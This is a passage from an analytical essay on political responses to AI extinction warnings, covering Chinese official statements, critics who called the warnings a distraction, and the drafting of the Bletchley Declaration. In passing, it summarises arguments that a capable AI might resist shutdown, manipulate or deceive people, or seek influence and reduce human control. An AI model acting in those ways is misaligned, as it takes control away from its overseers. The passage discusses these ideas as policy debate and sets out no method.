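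Drexel also suggested two strategic motives. Talks on safety might give China time to develop its own AI. And if its leaders decided they could not keep up without American chips, they might push for strict international rules to hold the United States back. The 2023 documents do not support the second idea. A government that wanted to slow the United States would have asked for a limit on the size of training runs or backed the six-month pause, but China asked for wider access and more sharing, which would help countries that were behind develop AI faster.

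These motives are compatible, and a large government probably has all of them in different ministries. On the evidence of 2023, the wish for influence and the objection to chip controls explain most of what Chinese officials said abroad, but the ethics reviews are hard to explain without some real concern at home. China would have given stronger evidence of concern by accepting a limit on its own most advanced models that weakened its competitive position, but it offered no such limit in 2023.

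Experts also disagreed about whether the motive mattered. Robert Trager of Oxford pointed out to Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms. Drexel replied, in effect, that American diplomats had tried to keep shared problems such as climate and space debris separate from the wider rivalry, and felt that China always linked them again. Some Chinese commentators likewise suspect Americans of using AI safety to serve the rivalry. In September 2026, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* reported Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to stop both aim to contain China. If officials in Beijing believe that, they will not see a warning from San Francisco about extinction as an appeal on behalf of humanity.

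### From the wild horse to "loss of control"

Chinese statements became more frequent after 2023 and came from more senior speakers. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious danger that people ignore. MIRI lists both, along with a new Chinese AI safety association whose leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng. In June 2025 Yao called for attention to "existential risks" and warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

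Officials also began to write about loss of control in policy documents. China published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, China's recent governance documents include guidelines for trustworthy AI that address "the risks of technological loss of control". The government's main diplomatic text of that period begins more positively, describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

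Xi himself said in the Shanghai speech of July 2026 that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控). He also asked "how to get along with thinking machines" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Zhang, a more junior official, had already asked for similar warning and response systems in 2023.

MIRI's memo summarises the speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control". That is a fair inference but stronger than Xi's words. The word he used, *shikong*, can describe a market or a crowd as well as a machine, and he did not say what might get out of control or what would follow. The memo, which collects encouraging signs, also leaves out Xi's complaint about national security and Zhang's about exclusive clubs. Xi did not mention extinction or existential risk. Like Zhang, he compared AI to a horse, but to a less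 unruly one, describing AI in China as a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

His specific promises all concerned access. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, open cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and bring an AI weather-warning system to thirty countries. He gave no figures or deadlines for the measures against loss of control. He also welcomed the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China had launched the day before. Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, called it a rival AI body and read the speech as criticism of American export controls. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) also described the speech as a challenge to American influence over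 the rules.

Xi also warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI. Analysts told CNA (*Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI*, 2026) that this draws on an old Chinese story about what the country suffered by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. A leader who takes that story seriously will see missing out on AI as a national danger in its own right, and one that has a precedent, unlike losing control of AI.

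The scientists continued their own dialogue, and in mid-2026 Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed another joint declaration with Bengio and Russell at a London meeting on preventing large-scale harm from AI-enabled attacks (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026).

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Fortune (2026). At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They took much the same positions in Shenzhen in November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In 2023 the American vice president had said that AI could endanger humanity's existence,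 while Chinese officials kept to the milder formula about human control. Xi was still using that formula in 2026, but by then he sounded more worried about AI than Trump did.

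## The critics who called extinction warnings a distraction

Most governments accepted some part of the warnings about AI in 2023. But many researchers in AI ethics, along with trade unions and human rights groups, objected to framing AI as an extinction threat. They argued that this drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

Some of the first objections came from scientists whose work the March letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered the discussion towards imagined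 "powerful digital minds".

An audience can reject a securitizing move by denying that the threat is real, objecting to the choice of referent object, or denying that the speaker has the standing to give the warning. The critics did all three, often in the same article. These objections need separate answers because a person with a selfish motive may be right about a danger, and even if the danger is real, governments may need to deal with another one first.

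### Competition for attention

In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main reasons. The first is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

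Other critics stressed that people had long been warning about ordinary harms. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote after Geoffrey Hinton left Google that experts had described the present risks of AI for years, and that people should recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

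The argument is strongest when applied to lawmakers, who have limited time and few technical advisers. If they write an AI law around the most powerful future models, it may not cover a small program that wrongly turns down loan applicants. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, saying that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

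The critics mainly objected to the referent object, meaning who or what was to be protected. They wanted governments to protect individuals, such as a person refused a loan, before humanity in general. They could argue for that without deciding whether AI might one day kill everyone.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that it was absurd to assume people could not worry about two things at once. Both were current or former heads of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They also thought the two kinds of danger were connected. If algorithms that keep people hooked on their phones are worsening mental health, for example, society will be less able to cope with every other threat.

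In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström treats whether extinction warnings are a distraction as an empirical question. If two neighbouring fields share a fixed pool of attention and money, one field's gain is the other's loss. But publicity for one may persuade people that the whole subject matters, which enlarges the pool and benefits both. Häggström cites preliminary but inconclusive evidence for the second outcome. He also notes that requests for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics researchers. On the safety side, Hinton called the replacement of humanity a more serious threat than bias, but added that people urgently needed to confront bias.

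Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but they accept that attention to extinction could cause some distraction. Their example of a trade-off is cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, which might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent extinction.

Other remedies serve both purposes. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued in August 2023 that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on why this might be so. Soon after ChatGPT came out, users learned to make it produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, despite OpenAI's precautions. People who wanted less racist AI and people who feared murderous AI therefore both complained that companies could not control their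 own systems.

Proof that extinction warnings diverted attention from other AI problems would not show whether the diversion was bad. Spending less time on biased algorithms would be justified if AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, but any diversion would be a waste if the chance were close to zero. Calling the warnings a distraction therefore assumes an answer to how likely the catastrophe is, even though it seems to avoid that question.

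### Did the warnings serve the companies?

Kayser-Bril (2026) criticises AI companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decision-making. The piece begins at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where the heads of several cigarette companies agreed to respond to evidence that smoking was dangerous by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a different method, which is to describe future dangers so terrible that current ones look small, and to present themselves as the only people able to control what they have made.

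Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the EU's AI Act, which threatened companies' profits. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. Elon Musk and other executives then called for a moratorium, which none of them observed. By September, Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the extinction statement, and seconds later she praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril doubts the executives planned this at a secret meeting, and thinks they probably just noticed that the story worked.

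Gebru made a similar accusation in June 2023. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she questioned the credibility of people who switched from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers while investing heavily in AI companies. These critics' doubts about the speakers are a reason to discount what an executive says about AI, but not a reason to think that AI is safe.

Parts of the argument are weak. Kayser-Bril attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Center for AI Safety wrote it, and many signatories were academics with no AI product to sell. In the speech Kayser-Bril criticises, von der Leyen also asked the European Parliament to adopt the AI Act.

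Frightening people about one's own product is also a risky way to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues take almost the opposite lesson from the tobacco industry. They observe that executives have usually played down the dangers of what they sell, and that a company that alarmed politicians and the public would probably get more rules. For example, the California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on large developers. Newsom vetoed it partly because it could burden the state's AI companies. OpenAI's alleged conduct also fits poorly with a wish to frighten the public. Whistleblowers complained in 2024 that it had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to risks.

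It is also unclear whether the warnings brought in money. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made people worry about faster development.

Price and Connelly compare the extinction warnings to those before the Challenger disaster of January 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the space shuttle's rubber seals, argued for hours that the weather was too cold for a launch. Their managers initially agreed and recommended a delay, but overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. Price and Connelly conclude that institutions should listen to experts with unwelcome messages and ignore attacks on their motives, unless those motives affect the experts' credibility.

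The comparison fits Hinton better than it fits the executives. The Thiokol engineers asked for a delay and kept arguing for it against NASA, their employer's customer. The company heads who signed the extinction statement kept building AI and didn't ask for a delay. They gave up little by signing, so their warning is weaker evidence of what they believed than the engineers' protest was. This doesn't show that they were insincere.

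Rishi Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* describes him as the "driving force" behind the AI Safety Summit and notes that he made numerous decisions as prime minister that affected the AI industry. The appointment will strengthen suspicions that the summit served the companies, but a job he took after leaving office is not evidence of his motives in 2023.

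### Is the danger too speculative?

Some critics denied the threat. After the extinction statement, The Herald quoted Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, who said the story of superintelligent AI was compelling because it was a familiar film plot, "but it is nonetheless false". Meredith Whittaker called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

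Other critics said only that nobody knew enough about the risk of extinction to base policy on it. *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, a June 2023 article by AI researchers in The Conversation, described "super AI" as even more speculative than general AI and contrasted it with systems already making decisions about people at work and on social media. This objection is easier to defend because the critic does not have to prove that the catastrophe is impossible.

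Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) developed this criticism in a review of the academic literature. They searched two large databases in September 2024 for articles on AI and existential risk, removed duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject, and read the remaining 81 closely. They found that many writers never defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or exceed people at the full range of intellectual tasks. Some assumed that consciousness would emerge as machines improved. Many gave probabilities and dates that nobody knows how to calculate, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil think such figures create a false impression of precision. Almost none considered the chips, money, electricity and political conditions that advanced AI would need.

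The review is a good criticism of those papers but weaker evidence about the danger itself. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that much of the literature on AI risk has appeared in books, blogs and reports outside the two databases. They also say that claims about such distant futures can be neither proved nor disproved, and conclude from this that policymakers should not give the danger priority. They call it a "wishful worry", a problem it would be nice to have.

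Price and Connelly draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The worse a possible failure is, they argue, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For this reason, emergency rooms run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home the few who are seriously ill. For AI, Price and Connelly suggest a rough limit based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. Nobody had shown that the risk of an AI catastrophe was that low, and they think the editors of Nature could not possibly have the expertise to do so.

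This reasoning could justify concern about almost anything, since nobody can show that an imaginary disaster has a probability below one in ten million. Price and Connelly avoid this problem by pointing out that many leading AI scientists were worried. Their argument therefore depends on the standing of the people giving the warning, which other critics had attacked.

Häggström complains that ethics researchers who dismiss the threat rarely say which part of the argument for it is wrong. In his outline the argument has three steps:

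- People can build machines far better than themselves at the mental skills needed to take over the world.
- They may do so fairly soon.
- Unless developers make sure that such a machine's goals match human values, it may develop other goals and put them first.

A critic who denies the threat has to reject at least one of these, and saying that it "sounds like science fiction" doesn't do that. Häggström notes that someone in 1920 would have said the same about a moon landing.

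He then speculates about why the critics are unconvinced. He suggests, for example, that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. Like the critics when they ask what an executive stands to gain, he explains why someone might hold a view without showing that the view is wrong.

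*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema by Blake Richards and three other AI researchers, addresses the argument directly. It accepts that AI could be involved in millions of deaths, for instance if a state connected it to nuclear weapons, but considers a flawed and not very intelligent system more likely to cause such a disaster than a brilliant one. It also argues that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and would want to preserve them just as people want to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. A superintelligence could do without humanity only in a fully automated economy, the essay argues, and people would have many chances to stop before building one.

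Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could probably overcome these obstacles by making money on financial markets or manipulating people into helping it. They find the earlier checkpoints more promising, above all the decision whether to build such a system. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound, because the signers of the March letter were asking companies to use such a checkpoint.

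AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, so the first two steps in Häggström's outline are harder to dismiss as fantasy. The third is still more open to question, because the incidents that Bengio described to the Security Council in 2026 do not show that a more capable system would try to take power.

### The open letter to Sunak

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) names some of the signatories, including Amnesty International, Mozilla, and British, European, American and international trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. Connected by Data, a campaign group, organised the letter with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, the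 main federation of British unions.

The signatories described the summit as a "closed door event" that focused on the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They listed people AI was already harming, such as workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode, and artists and small businesses losing income as large companies gained power. Kate Bell of the TUC said "it shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shaped the future of AI.

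The letter objects both to presenting humanity as the thing under threat and to who was speaking. It puts "existential risks" in quotation marks but does not deny them, and it says that tackling present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Its main request was for inclusion in the discussions. A prime minister certain that AI threatened humanity could have granted this, since extinction would kill the unions' members too.

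Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had said that only 100 people could attend because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. That doesn't explain how the guests were chosen. Swoboda and colleagues offer a better defence of the agenda, which is that international meetings tend to deal with problems no country can solve alone. Governments at a climate summit, for example, discuss global warming and leave local air pollution to national authorities. Britain could have dealt with unfair dismissal by algorithm at home. But this defence works only if governments do act at home, and Sunak was in no hurry to pass AI laws. Two days after the letter, Kamala Harris told an audience in London that AI safety had to include such harms.

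Some critics also argued that the frame served rich countries. *AI and the falling sky*, a 2024 paper, warns in its abstract that headlines about existential risk divert attention from how societies share AI's risks and benefits. Émile Torres, who has traced the intellectual history of these ideas with Gebru, goes further. By Häggström's account, Torres sees superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project, so that even people who want to slow it down are pursuing the wrong future. Häggström regards such critics as needlessly hostile to possible allies. A worker in Nairobi has as much to lose from a global catastrophe as one in San Francisco, but far less say over whether companies take the risk, so the complaint about representation holds even if the warnings are correct.

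### Fears for open models

Another group of critics worried about what governments would do if they believed the warnings. Some developers publish their models so that anyone can run and modify them, as Meta did with Llama. The Decoder noted that Meta was missing from the extinction statement. A government that thinks a model could help kill everyone has good reason to stop its developer from publishing it.

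The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) argues that fear of an all-powerful machine can lead to overregulation and put the digital economy under the control of a few organisations. If only licensed developers may build or release advanced models, the companies that can afford a licence gain most. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a related problem for poorer countries. Proposals to release models responsibly or to give different users different levels of access could entrench unequal control and exclude people with fewer resources.

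In this counterframe, the danger is concentrated power and the remedy is openness. It is mainly an objection to the extraordinary measures that the threat might justify. A person could accept that AI is dangerous and still think it would be worse for a few companies to have exclusive control of it. But Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, also denied that AI threatened humanity. In June 2023, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell publicly debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI posed an existential risk.

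LeCun and the ethics researchers did not always have the same allies. Häggström places him among the "accelerationists", who fear that safety rules will slow a technology they expect to do enormous good. Many signatories of the letter to Sunak wanted stricter rules for technology companies. They agreed with the accelerationists that politicians should stop talking about extinction, but the two groups probably agreed on little else. Meta also had products to protect, so anyone who discounts Sam Altman's warnings because of his job has equal reason to be careful with Meta's reassurances.

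### The critics turn to AGI

Since 2025 many critics have challenged the idea of AGI itself, whether it is presented as a promise or a threat. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies' repeated claims that AGI is almost here have skewed debates about AI's effects on society. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna writes that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge American data-centre programme, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed. By 2025, critics who had feared in 2023 that predictions of catastrophe would distract lawmakers from regulating could point to predictions of abundance being used for the same purpose.

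Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy. In the Internet Governance Project's 2024 version of the argument, the errors behind this illusion include attributing human goals and an instinct for self-preservation to machines, and assuming that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. If either criticism is right, governments that plan for AGI are neglecting the specific uses of AI they could regulate now.

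Here the critics are denying the threat, and the people who fear it have an answer to both points. They think a capable system might resist being switched off even without an instinct for survival, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while it is still running. Häggström adds that a machine without a body could still act in the world by persuading or deceiving people. Neither side has much evidence about how much such a machine could achieve through persuasion and planning against armies, laws and power cuts.

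Surveys give the critics some support, though less than they claim. Tech Policy Press's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a poll by the AAAI, a scientific association for AI, in which 77% of experts preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The article takes this as evidence that AGI distracts from better goals, but someone who feared extinction from AGI would have given the same answer.

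JD Vance and Donald Trump have both dismissed fears of extinction while embracing the promise of very powerful AI. Bareis and colleagues are therefore also wrong that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Many critics in 2023 wrongly assumed that belief in AI's promise always came with a fear of extinction.

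Some sceptics now attend meetings of people they disagree with. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) compares a conference on the dangers of AGI to a service in someone else's church, full of friendly people with an "unshakable belief in imagined threats".

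## Did signing the Bletchley Declaration mean accepting the threat?

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a statement at Bletchley Park, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Commentators disagreed about what the governments had accepted. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that they had "all agreed that artificial intelligence poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the outcome as a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes".

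The published Declaration ends with a list of the "countries represented" and has no signatures, so the countries usually described as "signing" it are the governments that attended. New Zealand joined a year later.

### The order of the paragraphs

The Declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", and the second paragraph lists uses in health, education, food security and clean energy. The third covers risks in daily life, including bias, unfairness, loss of privacy and deceptive content. The Declaration doesn't mention frontier AI until the fourth paragraph.

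The order alone is weak evidence of what governments thought most important, because negotiators often start with the points that nobody disputes. The wording is better evidence, because it shows that governments agreed to deal with everyday problems such as bias, but to study the catastrophic risks. They called the everyday problems "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". On frontier AI, they described "deepening our understanding" of the potential risks, and of actions to address them, as "especially urgent".

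### What "catastrophic" covers

In the declaration's most quoted sentence, near the end of the fourth paragraph, governments agreed that the "most significant capabilities" of frontier models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The declaration's warning was stronger in one respect than what most leaders had said that year. Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen quoted experts when they spoke of extinction, whereas the governments that signed the declaration made the claim themselves. The word "unintentional" also extends the warning to accidents, as well as deliberate harm by terrorists and criminals.

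But the sentence describes a threat without naming a victim, which securitization theory calls a referent object, and the word "humanity" does not appear in the Declaration. Governments also gave no scale or likelihood for the harm. "Catastrophic" could describe a cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month or the death of everyone on Earth. The phrase "risk to humanity" is therefore Silicon UK's addition.

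The Declaration's wording on loss of control is just as open to interpretation. Governments agreed that substantial risks "may arise" from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the researchers' term for getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Its inclusion shows that an idea from the people most worried about extinction had reached a diplomatic text. However, "issues of control" could describe a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a system that seizes power. The governments also did not specify whose intent counts, so a regulator in Beijing and an engineer in San Francisco could both accept the phrase.

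The Declaration did not specify who might misuse AI either, so each government could have a different culprit in mind. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that talk of cybersecurity at Bletchley seemed limited to threats from non-state actors. In Washington, by contrast, much of the worry about AI and cybersecurity was about China.

### What governments left out and what they added

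The Declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". It sets no limit on the size or capability of models and does not mention a pause, licences or penalties. It creates no international agency and mentions the United Nations only in reference to its development goals. It also does not mention military AI, a main subject at the Security Council in July.

The strongest verb in the declaration is "resolve", which governments used four times. They resolved to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a research network and sustain a dialogue. They promised action on frontier risks only "as appropriate". They agreed that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but no government committed to enforcing it.

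Much of the remaining text seems meant to reassure particular governments. The matches below between passages and governments are inferences from the wording and from what each government was asking for elsewhere.

- The phrase "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" appears twice. It suited China, which had told the Security Council that each country should govern AI according to its "national conditions". It also suited the EU, which was completing its own AI law.
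- Governments could classify AI by level of risk "where appropriate". The EU's draft law did this, and China wanted testing based on risk levels, but the qualification left the United States free not to.
- A "pro-innovation" approach was Britain's own policy, and the government had put the phrase in the title of its AI white paper in March.
- References to the "digital divide" and the "development gap" answered poorer countries, which feared missing out on AI more than losing control of it.
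- The signatories referred to "existing" forums five times. A government that disliked the idea of a new AI agency could take comfort from this, as could one that wanted the UN to keep its role.

China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, asked at the summit for AI to remain always under human control and for equal rights to develop it. The Declaration uses neither wording and only includes "appropriate human oversight" in a list of issues that need attention.

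### What is known of the drafting

Britain announced its aims on 4 September, when its representatives Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black began talks with other countries, according to a UK government news story. Officials had about eight weeks to produce a text.

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, the UK government limited the summit mainly to two dangers, misuse and loss of control. The government said that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. The first of its five objectives was for participants to agree on what dangers frontier AI posed and why governments had to act, and none of the five was a binding agreement.

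Little of the negotiation is on the public record. The best evidence is a draft dated 16 October, which Bloomberg obtained. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted enough of the draft to compare it with the final text.

| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Gravest harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant capabilities" |
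| Importance of misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks arise" from them | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Frontier systems | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
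| General principle | AI "must be" human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should be" all of these |

The most important change is to the wording on loss of control. The draft described AI systems as potential adversaries that might seek influence for themselves, which came close to giving humanity the outside enemy it lacks as a referent object. The final text describes only a technical difficulty and no longer mentions AI systems seeking influence.

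Negotiators also removed the word "dangerous" throughout. The UK government's announcement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still described frontier capabilities as "potentially dangerous", perhaps because the press office was working from an earlier version.

Somebody clearly went through the text looking for alarming language, yet the governments kept "catastrophic", its most alarming word. "Significant" harm also became "serious" harm, which is if anything a little stronger.

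It is not known who asked for the cuts. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety. It also wanted the agreed approach to fit its own legislation, including a focus on cyberattacks and loss of control, so it probably didn't ask for the softer wording on control. American officials are more likely to have done so, since they avoided the subject in their speeches in July and November, but there is no direct evidence that they did. British officials may also have softened the text themselves to keep the support of sceptical governments.

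The draft probably never contained the word "extinction". Bloomberg's headline was about "catastrophic harm", and its reporters were unlikely to overlook a stronger term. Officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October. If they did, Sunak quoted the extinction statement at the Royal Society a day after his officials had finished a text without the word. James Cleverly had also avoided the word "existential" at the Security Council. The British government was more willing to discuss extinction with the public than to ask other governments to endorse the word.

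### The argument about inviting China

Sunak's decision to invite China to the summit caused more controversy in Britain than the declaration's wording did. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), Liz Truss wrote to ask him to reconsider and stressed the need to work with allies. Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* that critics had likened the policy to "appeasement". Sunak replied in his Royal Society speech that no serious AI strategy was possible without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

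The British government kept China somewhat at a distance. Fortune (2023) quoted the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, as saying that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions for "like-minded countries". On the second day, Britain did not list China among the participants in the senior meeting, and Wu was missing from the group photograph. The Japan Times (2023) reported that his ministry later said he had been there.

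In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had predicted that no agreement with it was possible, and that "both were wrong."

He was right that China signed, but the presence of both China and the United States limited what the text could contain. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) noted that China, the EU and the United States seemed to agree on "very little else" at the time. Criticism of espionage would have offended China, and criticism of chip controls would have offended the United States. They could most easily agree to name a danger that was not attributed to any country.

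### What the participants discussed but did not sign

Britain published two further documents in its role as chair. Neither committed the countries present, and both contain bolder ideas than the Declaration.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables held on the first day. Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the one on loss of control. According to the summary of that roundtable, existing models posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether people could ever build a system that substantially evaded human control. But there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat. The participants thought stronger action might be suitable, "potentially even a pause in" some aspects of frontier development.

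The summary therefore raised both the extinction warning and the remedy proposed in the March letter. CSIS quoted the reassuring statement that current systems "do not present an existential risk" but left out the sentence about future systems. The summary of another roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, described AI's social risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". As at the Security Council, people at the same meeting used "existential" in different senses.

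The second document, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), covers both days. It reports that the roughly 150 participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing" but "expressed a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) gives a similar account from inside the meetings. Some delegates urged the others not to neglect bias, disinformation and lost jobs while working on more abstract catastrophes. Others wanted to discuss how poorer countries would get the technology.

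This disagreement probably explains why the Declaration gives each side a paragraph but limits its agenda for future work to frontier AI, as Britain wanted. The third paragraph acknowledges everyday harms and welcomes work on them in other forums, which had been Britain's position from the start.

Participants also raised "more ambitious policies" and agreed to return to them at later summits. They suggested, among other things, that governments should:

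- turn companies' voluntary commitments into law in due course;
- presume that some models are dangerous until developers prove them safe;
- test models early in training, before developers have finished them;
- require an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.

The presumption of danger resembles the burden of proof in the March letter. Governments could have written any of these proposals into the Declaration, but it contains none of them. This is fairly good evidence that some governments did not accept the proposals, or that Britain didn't expect those governments to. It is weaker evidence that governments doubted the danger, since many would have wanted more time before agreeing to regulate an industry.

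Governments also split over testing. On the second day, "a number of countries" and the leading companies agreed that states should help test new models before release. Sunak called these governments "like-minded". Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment and had advised Britain on the summit, wrote that all 28 governments had made this commitment, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Chair's Summary does not support his claim, and the whole group had agreed only on the Declaration.

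### How much did the governments accept?

The evidence that governments accepted a catastrophic risk is stronger than the charge of "platitudes" suggests. The edits show that negotiators weighed the alarming words individually and kept "catastrophic". Some governments also endorsed more than their own representatives had said. American speakers had not mentioned loss of control at the Security Council, and Kamala Harris did not mention it in London on the day her government endorsed a text that included it. Brazil, which had warned the Council in July against treating AI too much as a security issue, also signed.

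CSIS counted nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, that belonged to none of the main existing groups on AI governance (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI). A shared statement about frontier AI was new for them, so the declaration is hard to dismiss as something wealthy democracies routinely sign.

However, a government could sign without changing its mind or its policy. An official who considered superintelligence a fantasy but thought a chatbot might help someone make a virus could accept every sentence of the declaration. So could someone like the four researchers in Noema who deny that AI poses an existential risk, because they agree that it could be involved in millions of deaths. And since every government in attendance endorsed the text, a signature does little to show which governments were convinced and which were being polite.

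Neither the French nor the South Korean statement in Britain's announcement repeated the word "catastrophic". The French spokesperson welcomed work on risks that "certain Frontier AI models could cause", and the South Korean one said that Korea was a world leader in AI.

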